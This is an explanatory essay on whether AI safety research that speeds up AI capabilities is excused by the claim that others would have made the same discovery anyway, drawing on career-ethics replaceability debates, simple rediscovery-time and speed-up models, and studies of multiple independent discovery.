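# Would someone else have found it anyway? Counterfactual replaceability and the speed-up of AI by safety research

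## What does it mean to say that someone else would have found it anyway?

AI safety research aims to keep AI systems from causing harm, and some of it also makes them more capable. Suppose a safety team finds and publishes a training method that makes a language model follow instructions more reliably. Within a year, several companies have used the method to build better products, and part of the income from those products pays for larger models.

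Such an effect is a *capabilities spillover*, which means that work meant to make AI systems safe also makes them more capable or makes them improve faster. The best-known real candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. People compare or score the model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those scores, and further training makes the first model more likely to give answers with high predicted scores. RLHF came largely out of safety research and is now common at *frontier laboratories*, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. People still dispute whether the research made the chatbot boom happen sooner.

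Safety researchers have worried about spillover for some time. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) includes a questionnaire for researchers to judge their own papers. It treats clear "capabilities externalities", another term for spillover, as some evidence, though not decisive, that a piece of work fails to improve the balance between safety and capability. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning from human feedback, answers similar questions. Its stated motive is safety and it doesn't directly advance any applied task, but it acknowledges that better reward models may add to capabilities and so bring dangerous AI closer.

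The team in the example could argue in its defence that someone else would have found the method anyway. This is a claim about a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the team had not done the work, or had done it but not published it.

In the actual world, the team publishes in January, and the first products built on the method go on sale in June. In a world where the team publishes nothing, a university group finds the same method in September, and the products follow the next February. By that spring, customers in both worlds can buy much the same things. The effect of publishing is therefore to bring the products forward by eight months, plus whatever follows from those eight months. An outsider who looks only at the actual world credits the publication with the whole generation of better products.

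The answer depends on whether the counterfactual is that the research was not published or that it was not done at all. If a safety team inside a frontier laboratory finds a method and does not publish it, the team's employer still has the method. Withholding publication therefore prevents only the spread to competitors, while not doing the research would also remove the employer's advantage.

The defence depends on *replaceability*, the degree to which someone else would have produced the same result if this person or team had not. The people who first used the idea found that it was important to treat replaceability as a matter of degree.

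### The argument in career ethics

The argument developed in a debate about jobs. In the early 2010s, people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money, were asking what difference a person makes by taking one job rather than another. 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that began in 2012, often used the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had chosen another career, somebody else would probably have saved many of the same patients, so the surgeon's true impact is fewer than 100 lives saved.

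The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) illustrated this subtraction with an example in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Sophie, a graduate, could work for a charity and save ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she declines, a slightly less able candidate takes the post and saves nine. Sophie therefore makes a difference of 10 − 9 = 1 life a week.

MacAskill then applied the same subtraction to harm. Suppose Sophie becomes a petrochemical engineer, a job that speeds up climate change, and gives away much of her salary. If she had refused the job, another engineer would have done the work and kept the money. She makes the climate worse only if the company emits more carbon dioxide with her than with her replacement, and it may well emit less because she cares about the harm. MacAskill therefore argued that taking a morally controversial job can be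 ethically preferable, at least if one does no more harm than one's replacement would have done. The defence of publishing has the same structure, with the safety team in place of Sophie and capabilities in place of carbon dioxide.

Paul Christiano, who later helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI, had already given a more complicated account in a January 2013 post, which EA Forum's *Replaceability* lists as an alternative view. The candidate whom Sophie displaces takes another job and displaces someone there, who moves on in turn, and the comparison should include the whole chain. In Christiano's view, someone who chooses work partly for its moral effects slightly shifts what the labour force as a whole is willing to do.

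*Replaceability arguments are overblown*, by Ben Kuhn, disputed the premise that somebody else always fills a job that a candidate refuses. Many firms do not hire to a quota. Kuhn gave the example of Jane Street, a trading firm that hires as many qualified people as it can find, so a candidate who turns it down leaves it with one fewer employee. Kuhn called this "threshold hiring". Where firms hire this way, the subtraction fails because there is no replacement whose contribution could be subtracted.

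Even in an ordinary labour market the replacement is only partial. In the textbook model, one extra person who is willing to work in a field adds this many jobs to it:

e_d / (e_s + e_d)

Here e_d stands for how strongly employers' hiring responds to wages, and e_s for how strongly workers' willingness to work in the field does. If the two are equal, the newcomer adds half a job. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan worked through particular fields in 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) and got tentative answers across the whole range:

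| Field | Jobs added by one more entrant | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical school, British barristers | close to 0 | the number of places is fixed |
| Banking, consultancy | probably under 0.5 | other workers move easily to other industries |
| Charities | perhaps 0.5 to 1 | workers strongly want to stay in the field |
| GiveWell, a charity evaluator | close to 1 | it struggles to find people who meet its criteria |

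Christiano defended part of the original idea in a comment under Kuhn's post. He argued that firms raise their hiring bar as people enter finance and lower it as people leave, so some replacement happens across the sector even though it is invisible at any one firm. That seems right, and it suggests the answer is less than one full job. It gives no reason to expect zero, though, and Christiano agreed that many uses of the original idea, perhaps most, made people's analysis worse.

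In 2015 the organisation that had done most to spread the idea backed away from it. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, its co-founder Benjamin Todd stood by the surgeon example but pointed out how little follows from it. The example establishes that true impact is smaller than apparent impact and leaves open how much smaller. If half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. Employers sometimes find no substitute at all, and when they do, the substitute is often noticeably worse. Todd also conceded that 80,000 Hours had on occasion suggested that a worker's direct impact is typically near zero, had used this as a partial defence of potentially harmful jobs, and had been slow to correct people who misused it. He apologised. (In a comment under Kuhn's post, Todd had denied that the organisation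 ever made the near-zero claim.)

80,000 Hours returned to the argument in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which considers the claim that harmful work at an AI company makes no real difference because so many other people apply, and finds it weak. The person who gets the offer will probably do the work better than the runner-up, and so do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that these companies are short of talent. MacAskill has also become more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he co-wrote, advises against seriously harmful careers in the vast majority of cases, even for people who expect that somebody would replace them. Part of its reasoning is moral and does not depend on subtracting what would have happened anyway.

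### From jobs to ideas

Less of this carries over to discoveries than the shared phrase suggests, because replacements arise differently. An employer with a vacancy advertises it, but nobody advertises for an idea that no one has had. The closest equivalent to a vacancy is a known problem that costs companies money. If customers complain that a chatbot ignores instructions, engineers at several companies will look for a fix, so if one doesn't find it, another probably will. A substitute is less likely for an idea that answers a question nobody is asking yet, because no one is looking for it.

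The biggest difference between filling a job and discovering an idea is timing. Either someone else fills Sophie's job or nobody does, and if the runner-up starts on the same Monday, the subtraction repeats every week for as long as she would have stayed. An idea arrives sooner or later, and once it is public it stays public. The two worlds start to differ on the day of the actual discovery and start to become alike again on the day when someone else would have made it. A defender of publication therefore has to estimate how much later others would have found the idea without the first discoverer's help. This delay is the *rediscovery time*, and in the example it was eight months.

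Todd argued similarly in EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), when the host asked whether Jeff Bezos had used his talents well in building Amazon. Todd answered that in a winner-take-all market someone else would eventually have built it, and that Facebook, which beat many rival social networks, is an even clearer case. He added that at such a scale even a small speed-up is probably a significant impact. These claims are compatible, because a founder can be entirely replaceable in the long run and still have changed a great deal by being early.

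This is where the analogy with the petrochemical engineer fails at its most important point. MacAskill's condition was that Sophie does no more harm than her replacement would. The replacement engineer would have emitted the same carbon dioxide in the same years. But a replacement discoverer comes later, so if early arrival is itself harmful, the first discoverer does more harm than the second would have done, even if the second was certain to make the same discovery.

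Some lessons of the jobs debate still apply to research, including Christiano's chain of displaced workers. If a method is published in January, the university group that would have found it in September can build on it or turn to another problem, so the next idea may also come sooner. A comparison that considers only when that group would have found the method leaves out this effect.

An argument like Christiano's reply to Kuhn also supports the defence. Researchers choose projects partly by what others have left open. If no rival team was working on the method in January, that may be because everyone knew the safety team was. Without the safety team, a rival might have started.

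The substitute does not have to be the same idea, either. Sophie's replacement saves nine lives where she would have saved ten, and in the same way a cruder technique may give companies nine tenths of the benefit of the published method. If engineers would have found the cruder technique within weeks, the publication mattered less than we would infer from how long the published method itself would have taken to rediscover.

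### Inevitable, imminent, harmless

People who say that someone else would have found it anyway may mean that the discovery was *inevitable* (somebody would have made it eventually), that it was *imminent* (somebody would have made it soon), or that its early arrival was *harmless* (it made nothing worse). Speakers tend to conflate these claims, usually by arguing that a discovery was inevitable and then concluding that its early arrival did no harm.

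Inevitability, imminence and harmlessness don't always go together. A mathematician may prove a theorem in a neglected field thirty years before anyone else would have, in which case the result was inevitable but far from imminent. A researcher may publish a way to break into a widely used program two weeks before its maker can release a repair. If a rival would have published the same attack a month later, the discovery was inevitable and imminent, but attackers still got two weeks that they would not otherwise have had. A discovery can also be harmless without being imminent. A training method that needs a thousand times more *compute* (the computing power that goes into training, testing and running AI models) than anyone owns could appear ten years early and go unused until there was enough hardware to run it.

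Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. To establish inevitability, it is enough to show that many people wanted the result and that the ingredients were available, which is true of almost any useful technique. Imminence requires evidence about dates, such as unpublished drafts, parallel projects, and near misses by other groups. Harmlessness depends on what people would have done with the extra time, and even the direction of the effect is debatable. 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that slower progress now would mean faster progress later, because the world's stock of compute would keep growing in the meantime and developers could then use it all at once. If so, an early discovery might reduce the danger.

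The defence succeeds only if the rediscovery time is short or losing that much time does little harm, and showing that a discovery was inevitable doesn't establish either. Inevitability is also easier to establish when the idea is described more loosely. Somebody would almost certainly have made language models follow instructions at some point, but we can infer very little from that about when a second team would have published this particular method in a form that companies could use.

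Besides the rediscovery time, we need the *speed-up*, which is the number of days or months by which a later milestone, such as very powerful AI, arrives earlier because of the work. The speed-up can be far smaller than the head start. Finding one training method eight months early does not have to bring very powerful AI eight months closer, since other obstacles may hold it up either way.

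## How can the speed-up from one early discovery be calculated?

*Estimating the cost effectiveness of research*, an overview for effective altruists choosing between research projects, also models work on a solvable problem mainly as a way to get the solution sooner. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 29*, Nick Bostrom takes a similar view of discoveries in the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI. The first quantity to estimate is the rediscovery time.

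### The rediscovery time

Suppose that n other teams are working on a problem and that each has the same constant chance of solving it, equal to r per year. A team with r = 0.4 would take 1/0.4 = 2.5 years on average if it were alone. With several independent teams the rates add up, and the average wait until one of them succeeds is

1 / (n r)

If five teams would each find the idea at a rate of 0.4 a year, their combined rate is 2 a year and the expected rediscovery time is six months. The chance that none of them has found it is still 37% after six months and 14% after a year.

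Economists use the same rule to model firms racing for a patent. *Loury (1979)*, a page of notes on one such model, gives the general form, in which the teams can have different rates and the expected time is 1 divided by the sum of those rates.

Assuming a constant chance of discovery is a weak point. Doraszelski (2003) pointed out that in models of this type, the knowledge a firm has gained from past research makes no difference to its current efforts. Under this assumption, a team with a half-working prototype needs another 2.5 years on average, the same as a team that started yesterday. Real teams get closer to a discovery as they work, so if a rival was plainly two months from finishing, the rediscovery time was two months or less, even if the formula gives a longer one.

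### Teams that are not independent

Counting everyone who was working on the problem can greatly overstate how many people would have worked on it without the discoverer. Suppose that three of the five teams consist of the discoverer's former students and colleagues, who took up the problem only because the discoverer did. Only two teams would otherwise have worked on it, so the combined rate would be 0.8 a year and the expected rediscovery time would rise from 6 months to 15.

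Removing all three teams from the sum may be too crude, since some of the former students might have come to the problem by another route. If each of their teams would have had a rate of 0.1 instead of 0.4, the combined rate would be 1.1 a year and the estimated speed-up about 11 months. The sum should use the rates the teams would have had in the counterfactual world, and those depend on which counterfactual is meant. If the discoverer does the work but doesn't publish it, friends may hear about it informally, and the three connected teams may then be the first others to have it.

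Teams' chances of success can also be linked because they are all trying the same approach, and this shortens the expected rediscovery time. Suppose the discoverer and all five rivals use an approach that has an even chance of working. If it works, each rival succeeds at a rate of 0.8 a year, and if it doesn't, none ever will. The first discovery shows that the approach works, so the correct rate is 0.8 and the expected rediscovery time is three months. Using the average rate from before the discovery, 0.4, would give six months again, which is too long.

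Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, called the assumption of independent risks unsatisfactory, and thought the opposite extreme, in which all projects succeed or fail together, no better. They modelled two rival teams that choose from a range of projects. The more similar the teams' projects are, the more likely they are to succeed or fail together, and unusual projects cost more. Society benefits only from the better result, but the winner takes the whole reward. They found that the teams choose projects that are too alike.

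In a simplified case, two teams each succeed with probability p, and both succeed with probability q. Society gets the discovery with probability 2p − q, so lowering q by one percentage point is worth a full point to society. If the teams split the prize when both succeed, each can expect p − q/2 of it. A team that picks a more unusual project therefore gains only half a point for each point it takes off q, but pays the whole extra cost.

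If AI companies compete in a similar way, several of them will often be close to the same fashionable idea, so its rediscovery time will be shorter than the number of independent teams implies. There may be no other team working on an unfashionable idea.

### Typical delays and average delays

Rediscovery times are skewed, because none can be shorter than zero and a few are very long. The mean is therefore longer than the median, the time by which there is a 50% chance of rediscovery. Even if n and r are known exactly, the median is only 69% of the mean, so a mean of six months implies a median of about four.

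Uncertainty about r widens the gap. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Owen Cotton-Barratt models a problem of unknown difficulty by spreading probability evenly over orders of magnitude, so the total effort required is as likely to be between one and ten times what people have already put in as between ten and a hundred times. If a rediscovery time between 1 and 100 months follows the same pattern, the median is 10 months and the mean is (100 − 1) / ln 100, or about 21.5 months.

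In that case, others would probably have found the idea within a year, but the expected delay is nearly two years. When the speed-up is proportional to the delay, the mean delay is a better guide than the median. Someone who defends publication by showing only that rediscovery would probably have been quick leaves out the long delays that make up most of the average.

### From a head start to an earlier milestone

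Suppose a safety team publishes a method in January that others would have found in July. How much sooner does very powerful AI arrive?

Discovering a method in January instead of July may not make very powerful AI arrive any sooner. Suppose the method is only a one-off efficiency gain that makes compute go 10% further. From January to July, developers get more out of their hardware than they otherwise would. From July on, they would have had the method anyway, so if very powerful AI is still years away, it arrives on the same day as it would have without the early discovery.

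A milestone that falls within the six months arrives earlier, though by less than six months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data, cuts the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about 3.5 each year. At that pace, the field takes about four weeks to make compute go 10% further, so the method brings the milestone forward by about four weeks, or by less if developers are also adding compute.

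In their model a one-off gain would fade even if nobody rediscovered the method. They write the pace of algorithmic progress as

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the efficiency of current algorithms, E is the compute available for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Because β is positive, a higher A means a lower percentage growth rate: the more efficient the algorithms already are, the harder it is to improve them by another 10%. A field that receives an unexpected gain therefore grows more slowly afterwards, until it is back on the path that its experimental compute supports. At recent growth rates, Whitfill and colleagues put the half-life of this return at a matter of months. The result depends on their assumption that compute, and not research labour, is what limits progress. That assumption excludes a future in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing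 more compute.

An idea can instead raise the rate of progress. Better tools for running experiments would do this, since they help with every later result. Let the field cover one unit of progress a day without the idea and 1 + g units with it, and let others find the idea after T days. By day T, developers in the actual world have covered (1 + g)T units. Developers in the other world have covered T, so they are gT units behind. From then on both groups move at 1 + g units a day and the gap stops growing. To close it, the group that is behind needs

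gT / (1 + g)

days. With g = 2% and a T of six months, the speed-up is about 3.6 days.

This formula holds only if others find the idea before the milestone. If others would never find it, the gap keeps growing, and T has to be the whole time the slower world needs to reach the milestone. If that takes ten years, the same 2% brings the milestone forward by about 72 days. Similarly, Whitfill and colleagues modelled a lasting slowdown in the growth of compute and found longer delays for later milestones. The delay was about four years for AI that can do month-long software tasks with 50% reliability.

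The effect is largest when the idea lies on the *critical path*, the chain of steps in which a delay to any one step delays the final result by the same amount. If nobody can build very powerful AI without the idea, and everything else is ready, finding the idea six months early makes that AI arrive six months earlier. A contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagined science as a series of important discoveries, one a year, that people have to make in order. Whoever makes the 2025 discovery in 2024 moves all the later ones forward by a year. If each is worth $1 billion a year, that person has added $1 billion a year for as long as the pattern lasts.

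Progress often has to wait for something besides the discovery. Suppose very powerful AI needs both the idea and a new data centre. The idea comes in month 12 instead of month 18, but the data centre isn't ready until month 16. Very powerful AI then arrives in month 16 instead of month 18, a speed-up of two months. If the data centre takes until month 20, there is no speed-up. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) similarly cautions that when only some areas of civilisation advance, the others may hold them back.

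| What the idea does | Speed-up from a 6-month head start | Speed-up from a 15-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a one-off efficiency gain (milestone years away) | none | none |
| Makes all progress 2% faster | 3.6 days | 8.9 days |
| Lies on the critical path, with everything else ready | 6 months | 15 months |

Leaving three teams out of the count, which changed 6 months to 15, multiplies the speed-up by at most two and a half, while moving an idea from the second row to the third multiplies it by about fifty. People who argue only about how soon others would have found the idea may therefore be focusing on the less important number.

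### How to tell which case applies

The three rows of the table are points on one scale, which measures the share of the field's later progress that would be missing without the idea. This share is g / (1 + g). When g is 2%, the share is just under 2%, so the speed-up is just under 2% of the head start. For a one-off gain the share is zero, because later progress continues at the same pace without it. On the critical path the share is 100%. Estimating the speed-up therefore requires estimating how much of the later work would have had to wait for the idea.

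If people started projects in the months after publication that nobody could have started before, the share may be substantial. If they continued the same projects and paid slightly less for compute, the idea probably gave a one-off gain.

Counting all the work that uses an idea overstates the share of progress that depends on it, because most of the people who used it would have done something else. Suppose that a fifth of the field's progress builds on the idea, but that without it the same researchers would have made three quarters as much progress by other routes. Without the idea, the field would have lost only 5% of its progress. A six-month head start on the idea therefore brings the milestone forward by about 9 days, rather than the 36 days we would get by counting all the work that uses it.

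Citation counts have the same weakness, since they measure an idea's influence and not the difference its discoverer made. The forum post *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea* gives the example of oxygen. The discovery of oxygen had an enormous impact, but Scheele's work in discovering it in 1772 was worth much less than that impact suggests, because Priestley found it independently in 1774.

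An idea that starts as a one-off gain can also lead to a larger speed-up when others build on it. Suppose the method saves 10% of compute, and in April a university group uses it to make a tool that speeds up all research by 2%. If the method had appeared in July, the group would have finished the tool in October. The tool arrives six months early, so the speed-up is 3.6 days instead of zero. If the group instead finds something necessary for building very powerful AI, the speed-up may be the full six months.

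The speed-up from an early discovery won't always carry over to later ideas that build on it, because someone else might have reached those ideas another way. If a tool based on the discovery appears in April, and another laboratory would have made the same tool by a different route in June, the tool is only two months early, and anything that depends on it is at most two months early. In a chain of ideas, the speed-up at the end can't exceed the smallest speed-up along the way. A longer chain gives an early discovery more chances to matter, but it also gives other researchers more chances to catch up.

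The post about oxygen described a second group's parallel work as partly wasted. A commenter replied that a group already close to a discovery needs less time to understand and use it, and that several groups with a good understanding are more likely to reach the next discovery. If so, a short rediscovery time, which lowers the estimated speed-up, may go together with fast follow-up work, which raises it.

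### How the published models compare

Cotton-Barratt calculates the head start from the amount of effort, without counting rival teams. In this model, a problem takes a fixed but unknown amount of work. If others will be spending R dollars a year on the problem around the time it is solved, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R years. If having the solution a year sooner is worth B, the extra dollar produces B/R in value. The same calculation works for labour. If others put six person-years into a problem annually, a safety team that contributes three person-years in total brings the solution forward by six months.

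To allow for unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt multiplies B/R by p / ln(y/z), where p is the chance of success by the time total spending has grown from z to y. For nuclear fusion, the essay assumes spending of $5 billion a year, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current total. Each extra dollar is then worth (1,000 / 5) × (0.5 / 4.6), or about $22. Cotton-Barratt also counts the value of freeing money that would otherwise have been spent on solving the problem, but this rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of two.

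Cotton-Barratt assumes that the value of a solution in a given year does not depend on how long people have had it. That may be reasonable for a vaccine, which protects people equally well whether it is one year old or five. The assumption matters a great deal for AI, because it means the calculation counts the benefits of having a training method during the head start but leaves out whatever people build on it in that time.

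In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the lasting effects. Ord draws humanity's future as a curve and distinguishes an "advancement", which shifts the whole curve earlier, from a "speed-up", which makes it unfold at a permanently faster rate. For example, a rate 1% faster would do in 100 years what would otherwise take 101, and in 1,000 years what would otherwise take 1,010. A speed-up measured in days, as in the table, is an advancement in Ord's vocabulary.

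Ord then raises the replaceability objection. If something that speeds up progress was bound to happen anyway, making it happen sooner reduces the permanent change to an advancement. Ord thinks this is probably true of the agricultural revolution, which began independently in at least five parts of the world. The same reasoning explains the gap between 72 days and 3.6 days in the example above. When others are sure to find the idea within six months, most of the effect of a faster rate disappears.

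Ord also suggests that advancing all of humanity's progress by a year might take roughly as much work as everyone alive does in a year, and so expects even very effective projects to advance it by only days. A single idea can matter more within one field, which is much smaller, but anyone who credits one paper with moving AI forward by a year should be able to explain why the rest of the field could not have gone on without it.

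Economists built their race models to study whether competing firms do the right amount of research on the right projects, so the models are less directly useful for assessing a single discovery. Dasgupta and Maskin, for instance, assume that the winner receives the discovery's full value to society. That value greatly overstates what the winner changed, because it ignores how close the runner-up was.

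### Investment, new competitors and secrecy

The calculation so far assumes that the publication doesn't change how much money or how many people go into AI. Cotton-Barratt makes the same assumption about funding and notes that it could be wrong in either direction. Early success can attract other funders by showing that an area is worthwhile, but it can also lead them to put in less by leaving fewer good opportunities.

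Even a small change in investment can outweigh the direct effect of an idea. If products based on the method attract enough money to make the whole field 1% faster for two years, very powerful AI arrives about a week earlier, twice the 3.6 days gained from a research tool. But that money might have come anyway. If the same two years of extra investment would have started six months later without the method, the speed-up is less than two days, and it disappears once both periods are over.

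A new competitor may have a longer-lasting effect. If the publication draws in a sixth team with the same rate of 0.4 ideas a year, the average wait for the next idea falls from six months to five. The field saves time on each later idea if the team would otherwise have stayed out, but it may save almost nothing if the team hires its staff from the other five.

The formula 1/(n r) also gives only the time until one other team has the idea. The rest of the field gets it then only if that team publishes, and a company might not. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, modelled firms choosing whether to disclose an interim breakthrough on the way to a final innovation. They found that when the rewards for winning are too large, firms may keep the breakthrough secret, which slows innovation overall.

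If each of the five teams finds the idea at a rate of 0.4 a year and keeps it secret, then on average the first team has it after six months, the third after almost two years, and the last after 5.7 years. Leaks and copying would shorten these times. But if a safety team publishes a method that a company would have kept secret, it may speed up the fastest rival by only six months and the slowest by several years.

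## How often do several teams find the same thing independently?

Rediscovery times are hard to observe because once someone publishes a discovery, the people most likely to make it next read about it and turn to something else. The evidence is therefore indirect, and comes from independent discoveries made at about the same time, from rivals who had nearly finished when somebody else published, and from periods when scientists died or lost touch with one another.

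### Lists of coincidences

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, for instance, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone with the US patent office on the same day. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor.

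Another sociologist, Robert Merton, collected 264 cases of independent discovery. In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples". On this view, a discovery that only one person makes is the exception that needs explaining. Part of his evidence came from the case of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century physicist who left many results unpublished. Others later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work.

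Cavendish's work on electricity is good evidence that someone else will eventually make the same discovery, but poor evidence that they will make it soon. In 1781 he worked out the relation between voltage and current that we now call Ohm's law. Georg Ohm published it in 1827, which gives a rediscovery time of 46 years.

We can't work out how common rediscovery is from lists like these. As the economist Matt Clancy pointed out in *How common is independent discovery?*, they show only that several people can have the same idea. To get a rate, we would also have to count the ideas that only one person had, and nobody compiles lists of those. The lists can also leave out long delays between the first discovery and later ones. Gregor Mendel published the laws of heredity in 1866, but hardly anyone noticed, and Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns independently arrived at the same laws in 1900.

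Critics also questioned whether the listed pairs were the same idea and whether they were independent. Kang and Bekkers (2022) note in *The determinants of parallel invention* that historians still dispute whether several famous examples, including the telephone, were independent.

### Counting the rivals

A better method is to count how many of all the projects in a field had a rival close behind. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, did this for structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require scientists to upload each structure to a public database, the Protein Data Bank, before they publish. The database keeps the structure secret until its release, usually two to six months later. If a second team uploads the same or a very similar protein before then, it can't have copied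 the first team's structure from the database.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 cases between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams worked on the same protein structure, involving about 5% of the 67,297 projects in the sample. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded a protein complex on 27 March 2013, and a team in Leiden uploaded nearly the same structure a week later. The database released the Irvine structure in June and the Leiden one in August. Without the Irvine team, other scientists would have had the structure about two months later.

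The 5% covers only rivals who had already finished. Others had collected their data but were still working on it when somebody else published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams that lost after uploading, partly because they broadened their projects and built on the winner's results. We can't tell from the dates how long they would have taken to find the same thing on their own, because they changed course once they knew the answer.

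Coming second does less harm than scientists fear. The losing papers in Hill and Stein's races received 21% fewer citations than the winners and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but 85% of the losing projects were still published. When Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, the average respondent put the chance of losing a race between submission and publication at 27%, while the actual figure was about 3%. Only 9% of the scientists they contacted replied, and those who worried more about losing may have been more likely to reply. Even so, a gap this large is a reason for caution when researchers defend publication by saying that a rival was about to publish the same thing, because they may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

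Clancy's review covers similar counts for other fields:

| Field and period | What counted as a match | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Four sciences, 1966 survey | someone had already beaten the respondent to the result of a current project | 1.2% of respondents |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | several papers introduced the same lasting technical term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
| Structural biology, 1999–2017 | another team finished before the first result came out | about 5% of projects |
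| US patents, 1998–2014 | the patent office had to decide who invented something first | about 0.02% of applications |

Clancy doubles the first figure to about 2.5%, assuming that the average respondent was halfway through a project. Clancy also cuts the second to 2–3%, because one author can use a new term in several papers. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody else has published it after 20 years is 54–67%, and the expected time to rediscovery is 33 to 50 years.

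That extrapolation assumes that every idea faces the same odds. An average of 3% could also mean that 3 ideas in 100 have a rival who is certain to finish this year, while the other 97 will never have one. Others would find about 46% of the ideas within 20 years if the odds were equal, but only 3% if they were this uneven. The 20-year figures are therefore unreliable, but the first-year odds average 3% either way, so a randomly chosen idea in these fields is unlikely to be rediscovered within a year.

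The true rate may be somewhat higher. Scientists avoid projects they know someone else is working on, and rivals who stayed away for that reason don't appear in any count. Crystallographers, who determine most protein structures, once had an honour system that discouraged them from working on a protein a colleague had already started on, though it broke down as the field grew. The counts also include only teams that reached the same result, so they miss cruder substitutes that would have served nearly as well.

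### Idea twins

Bikard (2020), in *Idea twins*, found simultaneous discoveries through citations. When two teams make the same discovery, later authors tend to share the credit by citing both papers side by side. Bikard wrote an algorithm that searches for pairs of papers that others repeatedly cite in this way, and it found 10,927 pairs. As INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* explains, users can decide for themselves how alike two papers must be. Each pair comes with four measures: how often others cite the papers together, how similar their wording is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back to back. (After starting this work, Bikard discovered that several other teams had begun to study overlapping ideas too.)

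Clancy warns against concluding that twins are extremely rare by dividing the number of pairs by the 29.3 million papers in the database. The algorithm can recognise a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and at least three papers with accessible text cite both, and nobody knows how many papers could meet those conditions. A newer method for physics papers also leaves out papers with very few citations and can't match communities that never cite each other. R&D World reported that 64 of the method's 80 candidate pairs were genuine simultaneous discoveries.

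Pairs of papers that report the same discovery from different places can help show whether it matters who makes a discovery. Bikard and Marx compared such papers in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*. They found that company inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made outside the places where companies in that field concentrate their research. So even a simultaneous discovery is not a perfect replacement. If a well-known laboratory publishes a training method that a remote university would have found in the same month, companies may still get it sooner than they would have from the university.

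### When scientists die or lose contact

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, came closer to the counterfactual by studying fields that had lost a leading scientist. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Using an algorithm that groups papers by content, they found 3,076 narrow subfields in which these scientists had been publishing. They compared the change in each subfield after the death with the change over the same years in 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. They did not count the dead scientists' own papers.

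The number of papers by the dead scientists' former co-authors fell by 20.7%, while the number by everybody else rose by 8.6%. Among the most-cited 1% of papers, the number by everybody else rose by about 38%. Because these people already wrote nearly nine tenths of the papers, total output rose by about 5%, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

But the newcomers mostly took the field in a different direction than the dead scientist would have. Outsiders' papers that cited none of the scientist's work increased by about 16%, twice as much as those that cited some of it. For a historian who wants to know whether a particular theory would have appeared, this is evidence against replaceability. It supports replaceability when the question is how soon AI reaches a milestone, because a field that loses one idea may get there by another route.

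Azoulay and colleagues also found that the newcomers had stayed out of the field while the leading scientist was alive, apparently because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. There was little sign that the leading scientists had used control over funding or journals to keep outsiders away. If a well-known safety team deters rivals in the same way, the number of rivals at the time of a discovery understates how many there would have been without the team.

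It is unclear how much of this applies to AI. The dead scientists' earlier papers remained in print, so other researchers could still use them. Azoulay and colleagues also caution against extending their results to fields that are organised differently, such as particle physics, where the equipment is so expensive that a few large teams do most of the research. In this respect, training frontier models is more like particle physics than like work in a biology laboratory.

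Clancy describes research on the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and the share of citations going to enemy scientists fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers grew less alike with each year of the war. If scientists on both sides had kept making the same discoveries in parallel, the subjects of their papers would have stayed about equally similar.

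The Cold War kept American and Soviet mathematicians largely apart for longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on such problems. Yet Clancy sees no clear sign that American mathematics as a whole improved much after the Soviet Union opened up. The most important results may have reached American mathematicians earlier, or both sides may have found them independently.

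### What makes an idea likely to be found twice

Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the highest potential attract the most competitors. In their data, papers from races received 26 citations in their first five years, compared with 17 for other papers. Clancy reports that the most popular group of similar proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

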